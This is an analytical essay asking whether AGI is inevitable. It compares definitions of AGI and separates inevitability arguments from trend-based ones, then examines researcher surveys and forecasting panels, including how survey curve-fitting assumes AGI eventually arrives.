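# Is AGI inevitable? Why many AI researchers assume it will be built, and what technological trends can show

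## What it means to say that AGI is inevitable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across the full range of cognitive tasks, unlike a chess engine or a spam filter, which does one job. The term was once associated with a small group of researchers who held on to the idea of thinking machines through the "AI winter" of the 1990s, a low point for the field. One of them, Ben Goertzel, recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that anyone who talked that way was considered a "nutcase". AGI is now the declared goal of some of the richest companies in the world, and many of the people working towards it discuss when it will arrive but seldom whether it will.

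Someone who calls AGI inevitable may mean that it is physically possible, that it will probably be built this century, that it must be built eventually, or that it is only a few years away. Each claim needs different evidence. People argue for inevitability either from general assumptions about science and human motives or from measured trends in progress, and those who use both arguments tend to switch between them without saying so. Assessing any of these claims first requires a definition of AGI.

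### Which AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The company's newer principles put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), but the charter's definition remains one of the best known.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of AI experts and people with a proven record in forecasting, gives a much more exact definition of AGI. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

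Older surveys of AI researchers use another term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) define it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They exclude work where being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and they told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption".

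A system that did all desk work superbly, but at three times the human wage, and could not wire a house would meet the 2026 panel's test. It would not be HLMI, both because it could not do the wiring and because it would cost more than human workers. Whether it satisfied OpenAI's charter would depend on how much manual labour counts towards "most economically valuable work", and on whether work is measured by jobs, hours or wages. The charter specifies neither. A machine that could do every job on Earth cheaply, but whose makers kept it off the market, would be HLMI but not AGI by the panel's test.

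For the individual tasks in the same survey, Grace and colleagues called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could manage it within a year, should it choose to. If "feasible" means the same for HLMI, then HLMI could be feasible even if nobody ever builds it, and a forecast of HLMI is about what people will be able to do rather than what they will do. Grace and colleagues also asked about full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents put FAOL decades later than HLMI, though the two look like nearly the same event.

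Musser points out that generality also differs from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, therefore argues that "we got AGI when we started to have language". On that view AGI already exists, and the question would be whether it had been inevitable. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet first.

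Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that using the same word creates an "illusion of consensus" about the goal. They object to OpenAI's definition in particular because it uses economic value to measure a scientific aim. They want the field to drop AGI as its guiding goal. One can agree with their criticism without accepting that recommendation, since "AGI is inevitable" can be debated once the speaker defines AGI.

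The dispute over whether AGI is inevitable is now partly a dispute over what counts as AGI. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that it had arrived (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026).

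### Possible, likely, certain, near

Calling AGI possible is a weak claim, because it means only that no law of nature rules AGI out. As far as anyone knows, a railway tunnel under the Atlantic is also physically possible, but few people expect one to be built.

Saying that AGI is likely means assigning a probability to its being built, usually within some period. Saying that it is certain to be built eventually means setting no deadline and putting that probability at 1, or so close to 1 that planning for the alternative would be a waste of time. Saying that it is near means assigning a high probability to an early date.

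Anyone confident that AGI will arrive by 2035 must be at least as confident that it will arrive eventually, but a person can be sure of its eventual arrival without knowing in which century it will come. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts separately whether AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, when. The median answers were 80% and 2050, which together imply around a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

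OpenAI's charter is a good specimen of the usual way of talking. "The timeline to AGI remains uncertain", OpenAI wrote, which places the doubt on the date and leaves the event alone. (The company promises only to "attempt" to build AGI itself, so it did allow that it might fail. It did not raise the possibility that everyone might.)

### The inevitability premise

In its barest form the argument from general assumptions runs as follows.

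1. A machine with general intelligence is possible.
2. If such a machine is possible and valuable, researchers who keep at it will eventually build it.
3. Researchers will keep at it.

Therefore people will build AGI, sooner or later.

A popular version of the claim comes from the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris, in his 2016 TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* Harris argues that matter can produce general intelligence, because brains are made of atoms and already do. He says intelligence is people's most valuable resource and they want more of it to cure Alzheimer's disease and to understand economies, so "we will do this, if we can". He names three disasters that might stop them, which are nuclear war, a global pandemic and an asteroid. He doesn't include a deliberate decision to stop, because he thinks progress is already under way and people can't choose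 to halt it.

*Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016) lists three assumptions that Harris makes: intelligence is information processing in physical systems, people will keep improving their machines, and humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. The argument that AGI will be built doesn't need the third assumption, which concerns what happens after AGI, when machines might move far beyond human ability.

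Continued progress will lead to AGI only if the gains do not shrink too fast. The premise includes no date, and Harris argues that the rate of progress "doesn't matter", because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone". But suppose the first year of research brings one unit of progress, the next year half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on. Progress never stops, yet the total never reaches two units, so if AGI requires three, it is never built. The requirement that gains not shrink too fast is modest, and the record of computing so far gives some reason to think the world meets it, but that depends on the technology, and persistence alone does not guarantee it.

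People who predict AGI have long been more confident that it will arrive than about how it will be built. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this habit to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer who in 1983 predicted a technological "singularity", a point past which superhuman machines would change human life beyond recognition. Vinge wrote that the technical process leading to it "cannot yet be predicted" and was also "not important".

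An argument like this is very hard to test. If AGI has not been built by 2040, or even by 2090, the premise could still be true. Only a demonstration that AGI is impossible, or a permanent end to the research, would count directly against it.

### The trend argument

The argument from measured progress has a different shape.

1. Some measured quantity has grown steadily for years.
2. It will go on growing at about the same pace.
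3. Enough of that quantity amounts to AGI.

Therefore AGI will arrive at about the time the curve reaches the required level.

This one does give a date. If a quantity is now Q, doubles every D years, and has to reach R, it will get there in D × log₂(R/Q) years, which is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings left.

For the same rate of progress, the date AGI arrives can differ by years depending on the threshold chosen to define it. One measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in May 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, put the horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes for 80% success. If, purely for illustration, this figure doubled every six months, AGI would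 arrive about eight months later if it meant a horizon of one working day, nearly three years later if it meant a working month (some 167 hours), and between four and five years later if it meant a working year of 2,000 hours. These horizons also measure only software tasks, while the 2026 panel's definition covers every occupation that is not mainly physical.

Choosing the wrong quantity can weaken the argument more than choosing the wrong threshold. Fisher and Severini retell how the American historian Henry Adams based a "Law of Acceleration" on the doubling rate of coal extraction in 1904. Adams later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would come to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The weak point was the step from coal to thought. Present-day versions of the argument use quantities much closer to the subject, such as training compute,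 the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Each version still needs separate support for the claim that more of the quantity means more general ability, because growth figures cannot establish that.

Either argument can fail without the other failing. Harris says that the premise does not need Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If growth in computing levelled off tomorrow, a forecast of AGI by 2030 might fail, but the inevitability premise would be unaffected. The trend argument does not depend on a theory about what humanity always ends up building, though it does assume a continued supply of money, chips and political permission. Speakers go wrong when they take the date from the trend and the certainty from the premise, because neither argument supports both.

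### What the steps multiply to

Since the inevitability premise is a chain, its strength is a product:

P(built) = P(possible) × P(work continues | possible) × P(success | both)

The upright bar means "given that", and "both" means that AGI is possible and that the work goes on. Generous figures, chosen for illustration and not taken from anyone's estimate, give 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.77. Someone who is confident at every step should therefore still allow nearly a one in four chance that AGI never comes. To reach 99% overall with three equal factors, each would have to be about 0.997.

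Multiplying probabilities like this can also make a good argument look weaker than it is. Any argument split into twenty steps, with each step given a probability of 0.9, comes out at about 12%. Using conditional probabilities partly guards against this, because each step is judged on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. If AGI is possible and research continues for centuries, 0.9 may well be too low a probability of success.

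Suppose AGI is possible, and each year research has a small, constant chance s of producing it and a small, constant chance h of ending for good. The chance that AGI comes first is then close to s/(s + h). If s is 3% and h is 0.3%, again only as an illustration, that chance is about 91%. Waiting longer does not raise it to 100% unless h is zero. A ten-year moratorium would delay the outcome but leave the chance unchanged. This is why Harris has to imagine something bad enough to stop progress "permanently", and why a pause and an end to research are such different objections to the premise.

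Each of these numbers depends on how AGI is defined. By Agüera y Arcas's definition, AGI already exists, so P(built) is 1. HLMI would have to do every job for less than human workers cost, including surgery and house wiring, so a reasonable person might make the last factor much lower.

### "Must" and "probably will"

Fisher and Severini, who work on government at Georgetown University, use the name "transformationalists" for people who expect AI to remake society. Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who called the singularity "destiny", hold that this must happen. Weak transformationalists hold that it probably will. Fisher and Severini's example of the weak version is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2009 named two conditions, that present trends in technology continue and that superintelligence is feasible. He thought both were likely but neither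 was guaranteed. The strong version requires every factor in the product to be 1, while the weak version is compatible with a product of 0.77.

Fisher and Severini think the strong version is closer to faith than to science. In their view, anyone who holds it must be absolutely sure that non-biological intelligence is feasible and that people could recognise it, that the pattern of history will hold over the long term, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. This list is somewhat unfair because it combines the two arguments. Exponential growth matters to someone defending a date, but Harris explicitly does not rely on it. Someone who claims only that AGI is certain to arrive eventually has less to prove than they suggest, but still has to rule out a permanent stop, and nobody has shown how to do that.

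Public statements of the strong version usually come without an argument. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) examines essays by company leaders, including one from 2024 in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes the history of technology as a progression from melted sand to computer chips to AI. The paper argues that this account makes AGI look like a natural development and hides the choices involved. Yet Altman himself writes that the path requires "compute, energy, and human will", which implies that people could choose not to pursue it.

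*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds the same assumption in the US Senate's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight, where industry witnesses frequently suggested that AI development was unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal expressed a similar view about calls for a pause: "I don't think it's going to happen." This is a political forecast by someone who could vote on the matter in the Senate, and it bears only on whether the research will continue.

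## What AI researchers say when asked

AI researchers are more divided on whether AGI is inevitable than company leaders and industry witnesses, who often speak of it as a settled matter. About half of researchers say yes when asked whether AGI is inevitable, but when a survey lets them give a probability instead, the typical expert sees a considerable chance that it won't be built.

### A bare majority

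In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers whether they agreed that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable". Of those who responded, 51% agreed or strongly agreed, 24% disagreed or strongly disagreed, and 25% chose neither (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

The team found its respondents through arXiv, an online archive where researchers post their papers. It collected the names of 165,226 people who had written papers in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July. The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the questionnaire. It analysed answers from 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited. If they were a perfectly random sample, the margin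 of error would be about 1.5 percentage points either way, enough to leave even the word "majority" in doubt. But the sample was not random, because people chose whether to reply, and O’Donovan and colleagues assume that those interested in such questions replied more often.

They also didn't define AGI, and they warn that the answers depend on what each respondent took the term to mean. The question didn't mention a date either, as Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* points out. A researcher who thought AGI 80% likely might well have ticked "agree", since there was no option for "probably". Another might have been sure that machines would one day do all desk work but unsure whether that counted as AGI, and ticked "neither". The share of researchers who believe AGI must be built is therefore probably below 51%, though nobody can say by how much. UCL Centre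 for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), an earlier report on the same survey, lists "a sense of technological inevitability in AI research" among its findings, a description that fits about half the respondents.

Believers and non-believers also differed in what worried them most about AI. O'Donovan and colleagues asked everyone for their single biggest worry and sorted the free-text answers into topics. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or the difficulty of aligning AI with human values, against 1% of non-believers. Hype was the main worry of 2% of believers and 10% of non-believers, which makes sense, because people who doubt that AGI is coming will see much of the talk about it as exaggeration. Believers also mentioned privacy more often (5% against 2%), for no obvious reason. Only a small minority of either group named each of these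 worries. The most common answer in the whole sample was malicious use, at 11%.

Believers were much more likely to want AI development to go as fast as possible. Overall, only a minority wanted this, with Tech Brew reporting 29% in favour and about 40% against. Believers were also more likely to think that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. As a group they were more worried about extinction too, but the one in twenty who worried most about existential risk were not necessarily the ones who wanted to go fast. The survey can't show which belief came first. Someone excited about AI may come to think AGI is certain, or someone who thinks it is certain may see little point in going slowly.

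These answers are nearly two and a half years old, although the paper came out only in March 2026. Respondents gave them before reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem in many written steps before answering, and they have driven much of the progress since. The share of believers may well have grown, but only asking the question again could show whether it has.

### Four in five by 2100

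Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, in the eighth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. For the year this would happen, if it happens at all, the experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

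Multiplying the forecasts by 0.8 removes the assumption that AGI arrives this century. The adjustment is rough because the two medians come from separate questions. It gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, the 40% chance by 2050 already mentioned, and about a 60% chance by 2065.

The institute put the same questions to superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Their median probability was also 80%, and their median year was 2047. Most of them earned that record on geopolitics rather than technology, so some people who haven't built a career on AGI also expect it. But the agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because both read much the same news and, in many cases, the same forecasts.

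"Expert" is used broadly here. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 experts who answered an earlier wave included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. If the eighth wave had a similar mix, fewer than a quarter of its experts were computer scientists, and the 80% figure reflects the views of informed people around AI more than the views of people who build it.

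An 80% probability is well short of inevitability, since it leaves a one in five chance that the event will not happen. A median of 80% also means that at least half the experts put the probability at 80% or lower. The figure is close to the 77% calculated from the three generous guesses in the previous section, but this is a coincidence.

On the other hand, the remaining 20% is not the probability that AGI will never come. It covers several different futures:

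- AGI arrives in, say, 2120.
- A system does everything the definition requires but costs ten times as much as human labour, or its owner never sells it.
- AGI exists and the panel cannot agree that it does.
- The research stops for good, or the thing proves impossible.

Only the last of these would refute the inevitability premise, and the survey does not show how much of the 20% belongs to it. That share makes a large difference to the long-run odds. On the rough figures above, the chance that AGI has still not arrived halves in 35 years, from 40% in 2065 to 20% in 2100. If it kept halving at that rate, it would be about 3% by 2200, and someone with this view could fairly call AGI close to certain in the long run. But if half of the 20% stands for a permanent obstacle, the chance of no AGI would never fall below 10%.

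The wording about agreement among panellists also matters. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which announced the panel, objected that the institute had reported an earlier result as a plain probability when it had asked people what share of the panel would pick a given scenario. The institute changed its report. The AGI question does ask for a probability, but it is the probability that panellists will agree. A forecaster who was sure of AGI but doubted that experts could ever agree on it would have to answer less than 100%.

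The panel now expects AI to have a larger impact by 2040. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated that impact twice on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humanity. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of these experts who thought level 8 was the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. The question was about AI's impact, not AGI, and three-quarters of the participants stayed within a point of their first answer. Brockman's statement that OpenAI had reached AGI came four months after the eighth wave closed, too late to affect these answers.

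### Doubts about the route

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed AI researchers for a report on the future of the field. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) reports that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Scaling up means building larger models with more data and computing power, without changing the basic method.

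The survey had 475 respondents (AAAI, 2025). Two-thirds gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other physical agents, so the 76% figure may be based on fewer than 475 people.

The other answers suggest that many of these researchers doubted one route to AGI but had a different one in mind. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that 84% thought neural networks alone would not be enough. Neural networks, which learn patterns from data, are the systems behind today's chatbots. In symbolic AI, the older alternative, programmers give the machine explicit rules and logic. About 62% of those who answered AAAI's question on symbolic AI said it would have to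 make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. Their views on how to build such a system suggest that they think it can be built. In the chapter on physical agents, members of AAAI's own panel likewise see "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to agents that perform at human level or beyond.

So a researcher could have told AAAI that scaling would fail and told UCL that AGI was inevitable without contradiction. The AAAI result counts against a trend argument that rests on scaling, but it has almost no bearing on the inevitability premise, which doesn't specify a method. Salvaggio's title also goes a little further than the question did, because the respondents rejected a method and were not asked about a date. If AGI needs a new idea, though, it is reasonable to infer that most of them did not expect it within a year or two, since nobody can predict when that idea will come.

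Given a choice, 77% of respondents preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. Yet RTInsights reports that most either opposed a halt to AGI research or thought it could not be enforced. If most researchers share these views, that supports the third step of the premise, that the work will go on, even among people who would rather work on something else.

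AAAI published its report in March 2025, and the phrase "current approaches" has become harder to interpret since. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four sources of progress. The first is initial training on huge quantities of data, which is what most people meant by scaling. The others are reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success; extra computation when the model answers; and software that lets a model use tools and carry out long jobs. Todd finds that all four have kept working so far. It is unclear whether respondents in early 2025 would have counted the last three as "current approaches". If they would have, the doubters' position looks weaker now, but otherwise the doubters could say that the field did need something more than scale and has found some of it.

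### Company researchers and academics

Surveys answered mostly by academics may not reflect views inside AI companies. In the UCL sample, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025, including seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. They asked about AI that can do AI research, and whether it would lead to an "intelligence explosion" in which each system builds a better successor. An intelligence explosion is not the same as AGI, but anyone who expects one has a reason to expect AGI soon afterwards.

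Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves in this way. The others disagreed about how hard it would be. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path of step-by-step improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because even experts cannot recognise such an idea in advance. But the two groups' views overlapped. One professor said "I don't see any obstacle" and expected machines to search through possible designs, and so take over the work of a PhD student.

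Company and academic researchers also talk about the subject differently at work. Company researchers described regular discussions of self-improving AI, which senior staff encouraged. One said that even colleagues who did not believe in AGI took part, whereas in a university "you can't talk about this" for fear of losing funding. An academic said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another called scepticism "a cultural thing in academia", where people who don't criticise seem to know too little. Field and colleagues trace this caution partly to decades of broken promises by AI researchers.

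Each side can explain away the other's opinion. A former company researcher credited the confidence inside the labs to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone", including the memory of old objections that turned out to be wrong. Sceptics replied that companies have reason to exaggerate because they need to please investors. Some company researchers said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the labs. Salvaggio similarly argues that few students would train for a career pursuing AGI if they thought it impossible. If believers are more likely to join the companies, recruitment partly explains the confidence there. The employees could still be right, but their agreement is then much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of people who formed their views independently.

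O'Donovan and colleagues argue that "distance lends enchantment", meaning that the people closest to a technology are the least certain about it. The interviews fit this badly, because researchers at the leading companies are as close to the technology as anyone, and they were the more confident group. Both could be true if the typical AI researcher is not especially close to the largest models, which companies build and most universities cannot afford. But in the UCL data, respondents in firms of all kinds worried about hype more often than other respondents did (7% against 4%), so working in industry does not by itself make people believers.

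Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, too few to estimate what percentage of AI researchers hold a given view. They found ten of the participants through contacts and recommendations, and they do not claim to show a consensus. Participants also said that confidence varies by country. A professor in China said that people there mostly thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years off, and that Chinese companies "just want to use AI to make some money". Participants with European experience, particularly of Germany and the United Kingdom, reported similar scepticism.

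### Hassabis and Legg

The boldest forecasts come from people who run the leading laboratories. Demis Hassabis, who founded the lab that became Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years, in 2028 or 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said, as reported by Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Earlier that year his range had been three to five years, though outlets disagree about what he said and when. In 2025, TIME gave his forecast as five to ten years, or 2030 to 2035, and called it rather pessimistic by industry standards.

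Hassabis has a demanding idea of AGI. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he proposes to train one only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. (Hardly any human being would pass.)

On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). His date is earlier than Hassabis's, but the name suggests a lower bar, so the two men may not disagree about the pace of progress. Legg's forecast is also more informative because it includes a probability. It leaves a 35% chance that even minimal AGI won't arrive before 2028, while Hassabis's window of two to three years doesn't indicate how confident he is that AGI will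 arrive before 2030.

Neither forecast is a claim of inevitability, but both are far from the LEAP panel's, which implies only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Definitions explain some of the gap, since "Minimal AGI" is presumably a lower bar than the panel's test, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. The large 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues is not much closer to the two founders' forecasts. Its respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI, admittedly a stricter standard, by 2047, assuming that science continues undisrupted.

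Company leaders have an interest in short forecasts because the prospect of AGI attracts investors, but their recent predictions have been more accurate than that interest would suggest. Todd compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it the most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever company leaders expected in six months took six to eighteen months. Nobody has tested that rule over a period as long as AGI might take. If it held, Hassabis's forecast of two to three years would become late 2028 to late 2035, still well before the panel's median year of 2050.

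## How forecasting surveys build in eventual arrival

The year 2047, a much-quoted date for human-level AI, comes from a survey in which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked researchers when machines would reach that level but not whether they would. In October 2023 the group collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. Grace and colleagues published the full results in 2025.

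Respondents were asked when HLMI would be feasible, assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". That assumption excludes nuclear war and a civilisation-ending pandemic. It is less clear whether it also excludes a treaty banning advanced AI, which some respondents might not consider negative. The assumption sets P(work continues) close to 1 in the product P(possible) × P(work continues) × P(success). A respondent who saw a one in three chance that war would permanently end AI research could still honestly answer "2047".

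AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked the question in two versions. In the fixed-probabilities version, half the respondents estimated the number of years until the chance of HLMI reached 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years version, the other half estimated the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years.

The fixed-probabilities version assumes that HLMI will eventually arrive. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that HLMI is ever built has no year to give for 90%, and could only type "never" or "infinity" into a box meant for a number. The fixed-years version allows any percentage, but it stops at 40 years, so it doesn't record how likely respondents think HLMI is in the long run.

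People who had to name years also put the 50% point much earlier, at 17 years away compared with 34 for the fixed-years group. The assumption of arrival may have contributed to this gap, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Grace and colleagues found the same pattern across the survey's other milestones, including modest ones that few people would rule out.

The paper also contains a rough estimate from researchers' own experience, calculated in a way that turns any progress above zero into an arrival date. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance that area had covered in that time. Grace and colleagues extended that rate in a straight line, so 20% in five years means 25 years for the whole distance. The median projection was 19 years. Three people reported no progress, and the team replaced their zeros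 with about a billionth of one per cent to avoid dividing by zero.

### From three answers to a curve

To combine the two versions, the team turned each person's answers into a complete curve showing the probability of HLMI by any given year.

1. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability.
2. The team fits a gamma distribution to the three pairs. This is a family of smooth curves with two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ. The chance of arrival by year t is F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫ x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx, with the integral running from 0 to t/θ. The team chooses k and θ to make the squared gaps between the curve and the stated probabilities as small as possible.
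3. For each calendar year, the team averages the heights of all the individual curves. The average for HLMI crosses 50% in 2047.

Γ(k) is the same integral taken to infinity. F(t) therefore approaches 1 as t grows, whatever the values of k and θ, so a gamma curve cannot level off at 60%.

Suppose someone gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by year 50 but only a 60% chance of ever arriving. The curve 1 − 0.5^(t/50), which is a gamma curve with k = 1, matches the year-50 answer. So does 0.6 × (1 − (1/6)^(t/50)), which levels off at 60%.

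| Years from now | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple curve | 13% | 24% | 43% | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| Curve with a 60% ceiling | 18% | 31% | 46% | 50% | 58% | just under 60% |

The two curves stay within seven percentage points of each other for the first 50 years, then diverge widely. Asking for three answers instead of one barely helps to tell them apart if all three concern the next few decades. A person whose beliefs followed the lower row would answer the fixed-years questions with 18%, 31% and 46%. A gamma curve with k = 0.75 and θ = 100 years comes within one percentage point of all three answers, but it passes 90% by year 200.

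In the fixed-probabilities version, the same person would answer about 5 years for 10%, 50 years for 50%, and "never" for 90%. Grace and colleagues kept such answers but had to convert "never" into a number. In their 2022 survey they used the latest year that any other respondent had given, and in 2023 they used 100,000,000 years. With the 2023 rule, the best-fitting gamma curve runs through the first two answers but reaches practically 100% long before year 100,000,000, where it should be at 90%. That error of ten percentage points is only 0.01 when squared, too small to affect the fit. The fitted curve passes 90% just before year 200, so a person who wrote "never" is averaged in as expecting a 90% chance within two centuries.

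Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the same kind of distortion in the real data. When a gamma curve could not match all three answers, it often matched two and missed the 10% or 90% answer badly. One respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, reducing the remaining doubt from one in ten to one in five thousand. Yet when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the average hardly moved. The choice of curve therefore has little effect on the 2047 date, but it can mislead readers who take the graph's climb towards 100% as something the researchers said.

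Very few respondents wrote "never". Adamczewski's figures allow a rough count, because each "never" adds 100,000,000 years to the total. The 875 people asked for the number of years until HLMI gave an average of about 457,000 for the 90% point, which is what four such answers would produce. Perhaps nearly everyone else really thought HLMI was at least 90% likely to arrive eventually, or perhaps people tend to enter a number when a question asks for one.

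### A box marked "never"

In an older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom report the views of 170 people, out of 549 invited, whom they questioned in 2012 and 2013. They also told respondents to assume that science would continue undisrupted, and asked for the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or tick an explicit "never" option.

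In Müller and Bostrom's survey, two people (1.2%) ticked "never" when asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, seven (4.1%) did so for 50%, and 28 (16.5%) for 90%. Those 28 thought HLMI would never become 90% likely, even though it only had to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", an easier standard than AI Impacts later set. They didn't necessarily think it impossible, since someone who put the total chance at 85% would also have ticked "never" for 90%. Only the two people who ticked it for 10% came close to ruling HLMI out.

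Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages, so their published medians, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for 90%, describe only the people who named a year. Counting "never" as later than any date would barely change the 2040 median. The 90% median would move from the 50th percentile of the dated answers to about the 60th, which is probably some years after 2075. The paper's abstract gives the nine in ten chance by 2075 without mentioning the people who answered "never".

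In an earlier question, 17.8% of respondents ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". That is more than four times as many as ticked "never" for the 50% mark, so some people apparently ruled out every method but still named a year.

Factors other than the box may have contributed to the difference between 16.5% and AI Impacts' four people in 875. AI progressed for eleven years between the two surveys, and Müller and Bostrom's sample included 43 people from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, many of them sceptical of large claims. But the sample also included 72 people from conferences on AGI, who were far from sceptical, and the difference between the two surveys' results is very large.

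Müller and Bostrom also recovered unpublished results from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that marked fifty years of AI research. The organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, and offered "never" as one of five options. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 (41%) chose "never" and another 50 chose "more than 50 years". The 41% does not measure how many doubted HLMI, because the question covered every aspect of intelligence and not just work. The organisers also asked the same audience when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought, and 14% chose "never".

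### A gap of 69 years

Wording matters just as much where nobody mentions "never". In the 2023 survey, 774 people answered a question about full automation of labor (FAOL) instead of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and their combined forecast gave FAOL a 50% chance by 2116. HLMI covers tasks and FAOL covers occupations, which consist of tasks, so the 50% dates for the two should be close together. They were more than sixty years apart in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

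The raw answers Adamczewski tabulates are starker than the dates. The median answer gave HLMI a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years and FAOL a 2% chance. Half of those asked about FAOL gave it a 10% chance or less of arriving within 50 years.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. They point out that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues undisrupted. Before the FAOL question, they also asked that group about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had them name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

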